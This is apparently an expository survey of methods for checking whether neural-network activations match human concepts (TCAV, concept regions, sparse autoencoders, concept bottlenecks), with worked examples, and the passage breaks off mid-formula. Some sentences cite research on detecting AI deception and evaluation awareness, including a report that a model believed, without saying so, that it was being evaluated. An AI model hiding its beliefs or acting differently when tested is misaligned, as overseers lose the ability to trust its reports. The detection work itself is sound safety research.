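# Checking whether neural-network activations match human concepts when labels for the concepts are missing

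## Concepts, activations and what a check would need

Concept-based interpretability research explains neural networks in terms people already use. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or the next word, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activation, from the list before it. These lists are long and unlabeled, so nobody can interpret them directly. Concept-based methods link them to properties such as "striped", "has a bone spur" or "the user is a doctor", so that people can ask whether the network has detected a property and whether that property affects the output.

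Such a link can be wrong. A direction that a researcher has named "striped" may respond to grass or to high contrast. Checking the link against ground truth would require the correct label for every input that matters, and researchers usually don't have those labels. They might have a few dozen pictures that someone picked because they show stripes, and no labels for the rest. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, can substitute for the missing labels.

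*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), counts as concepts attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar inputs that a network forms, typical training examples, and phrases from a written description of a class. A stricter definition helps with checking, so here a concept is a question with a yes-or-no answer for each input. A property with more than two values can be split into several such questions. For example, "colour" becomes "is it red?", "is it blue?" and so on.

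### From pictures to a direction

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) splits an image classifier f in two at one of its layers. The part before the split, g, turns an input x into an activation h = g(x). The part after it, l, turns h into one score per class, so that l_zebra(h) is the score for "zebra" and f(x) = l(g(x)). The concept "striped" is a separate function c, with c(x) = 1 if x shows stripes and c(x) = 0 if it does not. No one can write down a formula for c, and a user knows its values only on a set P of positive examples and a set N of negative ones.

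These sets can be small. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, ran some of their experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine. They built on the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had proposed as a kind of thermometer for a network's layers. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that receives only the activation. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

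w · h + b > 0

Training adjusts the weights until the probe classifies the examples in P and N correctly, without changing the network. The probe's decision boundary is flat in the space of activations, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the positive side. Kim and colleagues treated this vector as the network's representation of the concept and named it the concept activation vector (CAV).

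A layer with only two numbers is enough to illustrate the method. Suppose two striped examples, a shirt and a tiger, have activations (7, 3) and (4, 7), and two unstriped ones, a cow and a lion, have (3, 0) and (0, 4). The arrow (4, 3) leads from the cow to the shirt and from the lion to the tiger, and it crosses the gap between the striped and unstriped pairs at a right angle. Its length is 5, so the CAV, scaled to length one, is v = (0.8, 0.6). For the shirt, v · h is 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 3 = 7.4. The tiger also gives 7.4, while the cow and the lion both give 2.4. The boundary is halfway between these values, at 4.9. A new picture with activation (6, 2) gives 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.0, which is above the boundary, so it is classified as striped.

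Nothing so far connects stripes with the verdict "zebra". Kim and colleagues make the connection with a derivative. Move the activation a tiny step along v and see whether the class score rises or falls. The rate of change is the concept sensitivity:

S(x) = ∇l_zebra(g(x)) · v

Here ∇l_zebra is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. The TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

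In the example, let the zebra score be l_zebra(h) = 4h₁ − h₂²/2. Its gradient is (4, −h₂), so the sensitivity is 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × h₂, or 3.2 − 0.6h₂. Four photographs of zebras might come out like this:

| Photograph | Activation | v · h (striped if above 4.9) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (7, 4) | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| C | (8, 3) | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| D | (5, 6) | 7.6 | −0.4 |

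All four lie on the striped side of the boundary. A step towards "more striped" raises the zebra score for A, B and C and lowers it for D, so the TCAV score is 0.75. TCAV counts only the sign of each change, so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every picture gets the same TCAV score as one that raises it a lot in every picture. Any random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test to filter out meaningless ones.

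The four examples do not determine a single vector. The vector (1, 0), which ignores h₂, also separates them, with a boundary at h₁ = 3.5. It gives a sensitivity of 4 for every zebra photograph and raises the TCAV score to 1. The two probes disagree about a new picture with activation (4, 1). The probe based on (0.8, 0.6) gives 3.8, which is below its boundary of 4.9, so it classifies the picture as unstriped. The probe based on (1, 0) gives 4, which is above its boundary of 3.5, so it classifies the picture as striped. Only the picture's value of c could show which probe is right, and the user does not have it.

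Examples rule out far fewer possibilities in a real layer, because the layer has many more numbers than the user has examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using 50 positive and 50 negative photographs for each. All 148 probes separated their training examples perfectly, but their average accuracy on new photographs was 81%, where guessing gives 50%. Perfect separation of the training examples is therefore almost no evidence that a probe matches the concept.

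It is also an assumption that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a classifier has to separate its classes, and "striped" is not one of them. If tiger, lion, zebra and cow sit in that order around the corners of a square, a straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line can separate the tiger and zebra from the lion and cow. Their method therefore allows curved boundaries and represents a concept by a region of activation space, though a region can still be wrong in all the ways a vector can.

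### Three questions about one vector

Suppose a probe for stripes has done well on its examples. Saying that the network "knows about stripes" conflates three claims that need different evidence.

If we had complete labels, we could check whether the activation tracks stripes on new inputs by running the probe on every input the task might involve and counting how often its answer equals c(x). That proportion is the concept accuracy. The inputs must include difficult cases, such as striped curtains, zebras in fog and plain brown antelopes on the savannah. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) estimate concept accuracy on held-out data, but warn that if those data are skewed, a model that has learned a feature that often occurs with the concept can still score high.

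Counting cannot show whether the network uses the direction for its output. Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a way to test whether information about some factor is present at a layer, but that information may not affect anything later in the network. Poeta and colleagues say the main drawback of explaining an already trained network through concepts is that nothing guarantees the network uses them. Evidence of use comes from changing something and observing the output. A researcher with complete labels could collect pairs of photographs that differ only in stripes and compare their zebra scores. Where no such pairs exist, a researcher can try to produce them with a generative model, as in the Causal Concept Effect, a method in the survey.

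Concept sensitivity is an easier substitute that changes the activation instead of the photograph, but it assumes that v is the direction of stripes. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) also point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that a TCAV score can show that a concept is related to the output, but the concept that matters most may be one nobody thought to test. They describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues could tell roughly what each network used. The photographs carried printed captions, such as the word "cab" on a photograph of a cab, and varying the noise in both produced some networks that relied on the caption and others that relied on the object. A network that did well with the object alone and badly with the caption alone evidently used the object.

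A direction can predict stripes well and raise the zebra score yet represent something that merely tends to occur with stripes, so "striped" may be the wrong name for it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built such directions deliberately. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 photographs that it had wrongly classified as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples, so none of its positive examples contained the object. On the test photographs, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical, while the directions for sink and toilet, which often appear together, reached only 0.44. A good part of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from the object's usual surroundings.

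*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) makes the same point about text, where a probe may capture a writing style that correlates with the labels. With complete labels, one could test which name fits the probe best. One would compare the probe's answers with c for stripes and with the corresponding function for each rival concept, such as "grassland" or "animal hide", focusing on inputs where these functions give different answers. That would require labels for the rivals too, and nobody can list all the rivals in advance.

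Few studies keep these questions apart. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does so at least partly. It tests whether its probes found the intended visual concepts or quirks of the data, and separately tests whether the directions affect the model's output.

### Four ways for the truth to be missing

Concept labels are often expensive, and concept bottleneck models need them in bulk. Such a model first scores each concept on a fixed list, then predicts the class from those scores alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes these two parts as a set of concept detectors and a front-end model. Because the prediction depends only on the scores, a user can correct it by changing a score. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that one score, and the predicted severity of the arthritis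 changes with it. On bird photographs, the models that Koh and colleagues trained got about 3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary classifier. Their best version misidentified the species in 20% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary classifier.

The bird data have 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, which makes about 1.3 million yes-or-no answers. The answers were noisy, so Koh and colleagues settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows get that label. This removes many errors but adds a few, because the label now describes the species rather than the individual bird. For knee X-rays, radiologists had to assess ten clinical features. In both cases, each question has a true answer that someone with enough time and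 training could find.

In other cases the labels exist, but for different data. This is usually so for a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds a layer of concept scores to a network that has already been trained. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) describe two workarounds in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Developers can learn the concepts from a separate collection such as Broden, which has labels for many objects and textures, and apply them to the task. Or they can use a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, to produce substitute labels for the task's own pictures. Pictures in the separate collection may look unlike the task's, and the vision-language model's labels may be wrong.

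A sparse autoencoder reverses the order of events: the direction comes first and the concept afterwards. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, it computes a list of coefficients a = ReLU(Mh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Mᵀa. Each row of the matrix M is one direction, usually called a feature. Training minimises

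‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖a‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sum of the coefficients times a constant α, penalises using many directions at once. Neither term refers to any concept.

The features are named later by a language model, which reads passages on which a feature is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one layer, the one described as "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. Even a score of 0.55 is hard to interpret, because there was no set of positive examples that the feature was supposed to match.

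Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think sparse autoencoders are best used to discover concepts nobody had thought of. For detecting a concept that people can specify beforehand, simple probes on the original activations do at least as well. The value of sparse autoencoders is still disputed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that partly random versions match trained ones on some measures, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in some layers of a language model do just as well as a sparse set of features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue for a return to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, but they still count learned features of this kind among the foundations of most current tools, along with probes and models that describe activations in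 words.

Finally, a concept may name something unobservable, in which case a larger labelling budget would not help. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling an answer as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and that for current language models there may be no fact that settles such claims. In practice, the labels then describe something related that can be observed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction for "being tested" from 16 pairs of prompts, one addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, so their labels record the wording of the prompt, not what the model believed. The same difficulty applies to the report by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders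 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, that Claude Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Many papers on these methods claim "faithfulness", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept mapping faithful if it has the smallest possible expected error against the true concepts on the task's own data, which makes faithfulness a matter of concept accuracy. They note that others use the word differently. Elsewhere it refers to how closely an explanation reproduces the network's outputs, which we call output faithfulness.

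Output faithfulness can be perfect even when the concepts are nonsense, as the zebra example shows. Suppose we call h₁ + h₂ "wheels" and h₁ − h₂ "moustache". These two numbers determine h₁ and h₂, and therefore the exact zebra score of every picture.

Researchers have responded to the missing labels in five ways. Some hold that a few labelled examples are enough, provided that statistical tests filter out chance matches. Others get the labels from a second model, typically one trained to connect images with text. A third group does without concept labels and checks a mapping between concepts and activations against the network's own behaviour, for instance by altering activations and observing how the output changes. More cautious researchers want methods to succeed first on data built with known concepts, where the results can be checked. The most sceptical argue that, without further assumptions,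 the data do not determine the mapping, because quite different assignments of concepts to activations fit everything that can be observed.

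## The view that a few labelled examples are enough

On this view, a researcher can check a concept mapping with a small sample of labelled inputs. The mapping is a classifier, since it takes an activation and outputs yes or no, and testing a classifier on a sample is routine statistics. The researcher sets some labelled examples aside before training, runs the trained mapping on them and counts the correct answers. The test requires no theory of what happens inside the network.

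### How much a small sample shows

Suppose a probe for stripes gets 18 of 20 held-out photographs right. The best estimate of its concept accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Twenty photographs are therefore enough to rule out guessing, which would give 50%, but too few to distinguish a probe that fails on about a third of photographs from one that almost never fails. With 180 right out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%.

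Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the interpretation of a neuron (a single number in an activation) as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that fits human labels, while interpretation looks for a human concept that fits a neuron or direction that already exists. The standard error bounds therefore carry over. If n examples are independent random draws from the inputs to be explained, then with probability at least 1 − δ

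|accuracy on the sample − true accuracy| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives n = 738. It does not include the size of the layer, so the same sample size is enough whether the layer has two activations or two thousand. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a probe in a large layer can separate almost any set of training examples, but this does not affect a test on new examples.

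A researcher who tries 1,000 names for a neuron and keeps the best one needs a larger sample, because some names will fit by luck. Yan and colleagues therefore divide δ by the number of names. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of that number, from 738 for one name to about 2,100 for 1,000 names.

The argument depends on the examples being drawn in the same way as the inputs to be explained. Yan and colleagues call this a mild assumption and think most existing methods meet it, which seems generous. If someone picks 30 clear pictures of stripes from a search engine, the interval describes the probe's accuracy on pictures of that kind, which may differ from its accuracy on the photographs the network has to classify.

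### Rare concepts

Many test sets contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but most concepts are rare in real inputs. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a probe with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of the inputs that have the concept) and 90% specificity (it doesn't flag 90% of those that lack it) will be wrong most of the times it flags an input. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 have the concept and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 that lack it, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, or about 8%. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

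Overall accuracy hides this. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, and a neuron fires on 5% of inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. The neuron's firing matches the concept's presence or absence on 95% of inputs, yet fewer than 2% of the inputs on which it fires have the concept. A neuron that never fired would match on 99.9%. Of the five measures they compared, accuracy needed the fewest samples to give a stable estimate, but it is close to useless for a concept this rare.

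A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not reward a classifier for always answering no. Its error bound, however, contains the concept's frequency ρ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n)

With ρ = 0.001, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 740,000 random inputs instead of 738. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why labelling more random inputs is a bad plan.

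A defender of small samples can reply that nobody has to sample that way. Labelling 100 of the inputs a probe flags is enough to estimate what share of its flags is correct, however rare the concept is. If only eight of them have the concept, the probe is no good as a detector. Checking for false alarms is also easy, because almost any random input lacks the concept. If a probe raises no false alarm on 300 such inputs, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Finding the inputs the probe misses takes more work. If 1% of inputs have the concept, someone would have to look through about 2,000 random inputs to collect 20 that have it.

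A concept score that is accurate on average can still be wrong for a particular input, and errors accumulate when an explanation uses several concepts. If five concept scores are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, looked for such errors behind correct diagnoses in five collections of medical images. With the strongest existing method they tested, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept. Their method uses fewer concepts and lets the concept predictor abstain when it is uncertain, which reduced this to 9.6%. They estimate uncertainty by repeating a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. Other researchers build such estimates on CLIP, a vision-language model.

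### Training with a handful of positives

Rare concepts also leave few positive examples for training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) considered a developer who has thousands of records of an AI behaving well and only a few of it misbehaving. They trained probes on language models with 1 to 10 positive examples for two concepts, spam in emails and dishonesty. The dishonesty examples came from a benchmark in which a model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a different answer.

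Using all available negatives worked better than using only as many as there were positives. With 1,750 ordinary emails, the AUC of the five best probes rose by 0.045 on average, and the share of spam they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by 9.3 percentage points. For dishonesty, with 340 negatives, the gains were 0.055 and 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives added almost nothing to the AUC. Doubling the positives with spam that a language model wrote from the real examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty this way made the probes worse, possibly because they began to detect the language model's style.

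These results support training on very few positives, at least for concepts as easy as spam. They give weaker support for testing on very few, because Tyagi and Heimersheim measured success on a held-out set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, which a developer with three known cases of misbehaviour doesn't have. The gains also didn't fully carry over to spam text messages, a different kind of spam, where the probes trained with many negatives caught about 3 percentage points less spam than the balanced ones.

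In other work on language models, the necessary number is somewhat higher. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares a probe trained on 100 labels with a concept vector trained on 1,000, for environmental, social and governance themes in text. The probe was at least as accurate as the vector in 7 of 12 combinations of model and theme, and in 9 of 12 when it was trained on 250 labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) gives tens to hundreds of labelled examples as the usual range. In its experiments with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, the number needed to reach half the possible gain depended much more on the concept and the data split than on the model, so the number that is enough for one concept is a poor guide to how many another will need.

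### Testing a TCAV score against chance

Accuracy on held-out examples shows whether a probe tracks a concept. Kim and colleagues also wanted to test whether the concept affects the network's prediction of a class. A single TCAV score of 0.75 could be due to chance, since even random pictures yield a vector.

Their test keeps the concept pictures and retrains the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set of negatives. Each run gives a TCAV score. If the direction had no consistent effect on the class, its sensitivity would be positive about as often as negative and the scores would centre on 0.5. With R runs, an average score m and a standard deviation s, the test computes

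t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √R)

and accepts the concept only if so large a value, in either direction, would be very unlikely by chance. Kim and colleagues also halve the usual threshold for the p-value, to allow for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras. It failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always came out as the most important concept for zebras.

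With 500 runs, even a small effect passes the test. An average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives t ≈ 4.5, far beyond the threshold, though a score of 0.52 is hardly interesting. The concept pictures are also the same in every run. If they all show grass, all 500 vectors can pick up grass, and the results will still be consistent across runs.

Later work found that the score is less stable than the vector behind it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that under fairly weak conditions the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. They confirmed this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling, because the score counts how many sensitivities are positive and ignores their size. If photograph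 D in the zebra example had a sensitivity of −0.01 instead of −0.4, retraining the vector could move it to +0.01 and raise the TCAV score from 0.75 to 1. Adding negatives makes such movements smaller, but the sensitivity of a photograph whose true value is zero can still change sign with each retraining.

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that a fixed budget of random pictures is best divided among several runs, whose scores are then averaged. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree. They would spend the whole budget on one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

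score = average over the class of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here S(x) is the concept sensitivity, τ(x) is its standard deviation over different samples of training pictures, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. Under their assumptions, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 1, moving photograph D from −0.01 to +0.01 changes the score by only 0.002. A flatter version of the curve reproduces the average over several runs with about a third less variance. A smooth curve looks like the better fix for anyone who wants a reproducible score, because it removes the jump that caused the problem, though neither fix addresses the choice of concept pictures.

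### Regions instead of directions

A linear probe can also fail a held-out test when the concept is present in the activations but has the wrong shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar made this point with the tiger, lion, zebra and cow at the corners of a square, and coordinates make it easy to verify. Put the tiger at (1, 1), the lion at (1, −1), the zebra at (−1, −1) and the cow at (−1, 1). Let the network's last layer compute these scores:

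- tiger: h₁ + h₂
- lion: h₁ − h₂
- zebra: −h₁ − h₂
- cow: −h₁ + h₂

At each corner the right animal scores 2 and the others score 0 or −2, so the network classifies all four correctly, with a straight boundary between any two classes. A linear probe for stripes needs w · h + b to be positive for both the tiger and the zebra. Their corners are opposite, so adding the two conditions cancels w and leaves b > 0. The value must be negative for the lion and the cow, which gives b < 0 in the same way, so no linear probe can classify all four animals correctly by stripes.

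Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the straight boundary with a smoothness assumption. They assume that activation space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and that nearby activations in a well-populated area belong to the same region. The striped region can then have separate parts, one around the tigers and another around the zebras.

To measure closeness they use a kernel κ, a function that is large for nearby activations and small for distant ones. Their usual choice is κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²), where γ sets how fast closeness fades. With n positive examples at activations p₁, …, pₙ and n negative ones at q₁, …, qₙ, the concept density at h is

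ρ(h) = (1/n) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/n) Σ κ(h, qᵢ)

With one example at each corner, γ = 1 and a new picture at (0.8, 0.9), the picture's closeness is 0.951 to the tiger, 0.001 to the zebra, 0.026 to the lion and 0.039 to the cow. The density is (0.951 + 0.001)/2 − (0.026 + 0.039)/2, or about 0.44, which is evidence for stripes. The four terms cancel at the centre of the square, so the density there is zero. It is also close to zero far from all the examples, where there is no evidence either way.

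Computing the density means comparing each new input with every example. A support vector classifier is more economical. It answers "striped" if

Σ aᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − Σ bᵢ κ(h, qᵢ) + β > 0

and training chooses the constant β and the weights aᵢ and bᵢ, many of which can be zero, so that only some of the examples count. The set of activations for which the answer is yes is the concept activation region. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its inputs whose activations fall inside that region. All four zebra photographs in the earlier example lay on the striped side of the boundary, so if that side is the region, their TCAR score is 1, while their TCAV score was 0.75.

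Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that the regions stay the same under any isometry, which is a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation. The kernel depends only on distances, so the density, the training problem and its solution do not change. If every activation is rotated and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same too. The guarantee does not extend to stretching. If h₁ is multiplied by ten and the next layer divides it by ten, the outputs again stay the same, but the distances change, so the region may too.

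Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. For each concept, they trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and measured accuracy on a balanced held-out set of 100. The regions were more accurate than linear probes, particularly in later layers. The size of the advantage depended on the network, and was only two percentage points (89% against 87%) on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the birds. For digits, accuracy stopped improving above about 200 examples, which is a rough guide to what "a few" means for this method.

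They then compared the scores with human annotations. For each pair of class and concept, they took the share of inputs in the class that people had marked as having the concept and correlated it with the TCAR and TCAV scores:

| Data | Concepts | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4, such as "loop" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 types of abnormal beat | 0.99 | 0.74 |
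| Birds | 112, such as wing colour | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings. When Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the backgrounds of the bird photographs with random scenes, the correlation for TCAR fell only from 0.86 to 0.82.

The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, which measures whether a concept raises the class score, not how often it occurs in the class. The TCAR score does not involve the class score, so a high value is no evidence that the network uses the concept. The labels are also a problem, because every handwritten 2 counts as having a loop, whether or not the writer drew one, and the bird attributes are majority votes for a whole species. A region that collects the right digits or species would do very well without detecting any loops or wing colours. In the square, such a region would mean "tiger or zebra" rather than "striped", which could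 be tested with a picture of a striped curtain.

A small experiment with text has a similar weakness. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 90 positive sentences to train a region for "positive adjective" on a network that classifies film reviews. The region was right on 87% of 60 held-out sentences. All the negative sentences came from a collection of poems, so some of that accuracy may reflect the difference between poetry and prose. Testing on more sentences from the same two sources would narrow the confidence interval but would not show how much that difference contributed.

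### Choosing which inputs people see

If labels are expensive, it makes sense to spend them where they tell us most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, worked out how to do this for short descriptions of neurons, such as "ground beetle". Earlier studies mostly showed people the pictures on which a neuron is most active and asked whether the description fits. That leaves out weaker activity, and it leaves out beetles that do not activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate the correlation between the neuron's activity a and the presence of the concept c over a whole collection D of pictures:

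r = average over D of ā(x) · c̄(x)

The bars mean that each quantity has been standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The activity costs almost nothing to compute, but people have to judge whether the concept is present in each picture. Labelling the whole collection for one neuron and one description would cost about $600 with three raters per picture.

A small random sample does not work, because most concepts are too rare. If one picture in a thousand shows a ground beetle, a random sample of 90 contains none at all 91% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which means drawing informative inputs more often and then correcting for having done so. The most informative pictures are those for which the product ā · c̄ is large in either direction. Since c is unknown, they substitute a guess from SigLIP, a model that scores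 how well a text fits an image, and draw each picture with probability

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄_SigLIP(x) + 0.001|

where the small constant is there to give every picture some chance. People then label the m pictures drawn, and the estimate is

r̂ = (1/m) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · ā(x) · c̄(x)

with p(x) = 1/|D|, the probability under uniform sampling. A picture that was 30 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 1/30. The mean and standard deviation of c need the same correction. Bad guesses from SigLIP make the estimate noisier, but they do not systematically push it up or down, because the labels still come from people. This method reached the same error as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

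The raters make mistakes too. On clear concepts such as "lizard", workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. For a rare concept, that produces more false positives than true ones, just as with the probe above. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If π is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, η is the error rate and k of R raters answer yes, then

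P(concept present) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᴿ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᴿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᴿ⁻ᵏ]

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, two raters who both answer yes raise the probability only to 31%, whereas a majority vote would record a definite yes. If SigLIP's score for the picture puts π at 0.5, the same two answers raise it to 98%. Using SigLIP for π cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which is optimistic for pictures that would mislead anyone, such as one of a beetle from a similar species. Used this way, SigLIP also influences the labels, as well as the choice of pictures.

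Oikarinen and colleagues checked both steps in simulations with known labels and in a small study of 5 neurons, with 300 pictures and 9 raters per picture. In the main study, they compared five methods of describing neurons on 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image classifiers. Two raters judged 90 pictures for each of the 1,000 neuron-description pairs. The study cost $720, or 72 cents a pair, and they estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000. Based on the small study, they expected the estimated correlations to be off by about 12% on average with SigLIP's prior and about 16% with a prior of 1% for every picture.

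The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of 0.19, and the other four were between 0.12 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity, so even the best descriptions leave out most of what these neurons respond to. The study's version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, which could give it an advantage when SigLIP also supplies the prior. It still came first with the uniform prior, though by a smaller margin. The study drew its pictures with known probabilities from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the sampling assumption holds by design for photographs like those in ImageNet.

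## The view that other models can supply the missing labels

Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to decide which pictures people should label. Other researchers let such a model provide the labels. They argue that a model trained on a vast number of captions and web pages has already learned how people use words such as "striped" and can apply them to any number of inputs at little cost. Its labels will contain mistakes, as paid raters' labels do. Someone who wants to know which of several thousand concepts matter in a network has little choice but to use a model, because nobody will pay people to check every picture for all of them.

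### From a phrase to a concept layer

The usual labeller for images is CLIP, which consists of one network for pictures and one for text. Both turn their input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on pictures with captions, so that a picture's vector u points in nearly the same direction as the vector t of a phrase that fits it. The score of a picture for a phrase is the cosine of the angle θ between the two:

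cos θ = u · t / (‖u‖ ‖t‖)

Adding a concept only takes typing a phrase, but turning the scores into yes-or-no labels requires choosing a cut-off. A picture that fits a phrase often scores only about 0.3 and an unrelated one about 0.2, and the best cut-off may differ between phrases.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to build a concept layer from such scores without retraining the network. One is the label-free concept bottleneck model, which finds a direction for each phrase in the network's own activations. It takes CLIP's scores for the phrase on a set of unlabelled pictures and searches for the direction v whose values v · h on the same pictures are most similar to those scores, again measured by the cosine. A linear classifier then predicts the class from these values, and its weights are used as the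 importance of each concept.

Suppose CLIP scores the shirt, tiger, cow and lion from the first example 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for "stripes". The direction that best matches these scores, scaled to length one, is (0.75, 0.66), which is close to the CAV of (0.8, 0.6) that came from human labels. The pictures' values along this direction have a cosine similarity of 0.963 with CLIP's scores. As with probes trained on few examples, a good match in a real layer means little unless there are many more pictures than numbers in the activation.

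Post-hoc concept bottleneck models can skip the search. In the version that Piratla and colleagues test, a linear model predicts the network's class scores directly from CLIP's concept scores. This is simpler, but the concept scores describe what CLIP detects. If pictures of dogs often show collars, "collar" can get a large weight for "dog" even if the network's activations contain no information about collars.

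### U-ACE

Both methods treat every concept score as equally reliable. Piratla and colleagues' method, U-ACE (uncertainty-aware concept explanations), estimates the error in each score and gives less weight to concepts with large errors.

The error comes from the quality of the match. Let α be the angle whose cosine is the best match for a phrase, so cos α = 0.963 for "stripes". In CLIP's space, a picture lies at angle θ from the phrase. If the network's version of the concept is off by α, the picture should lie somewhere between θ − α and θ + α from that version. The cosines at the two ends are

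cos(θ ± α) = cos θ cos α ∓ sin θ sin α

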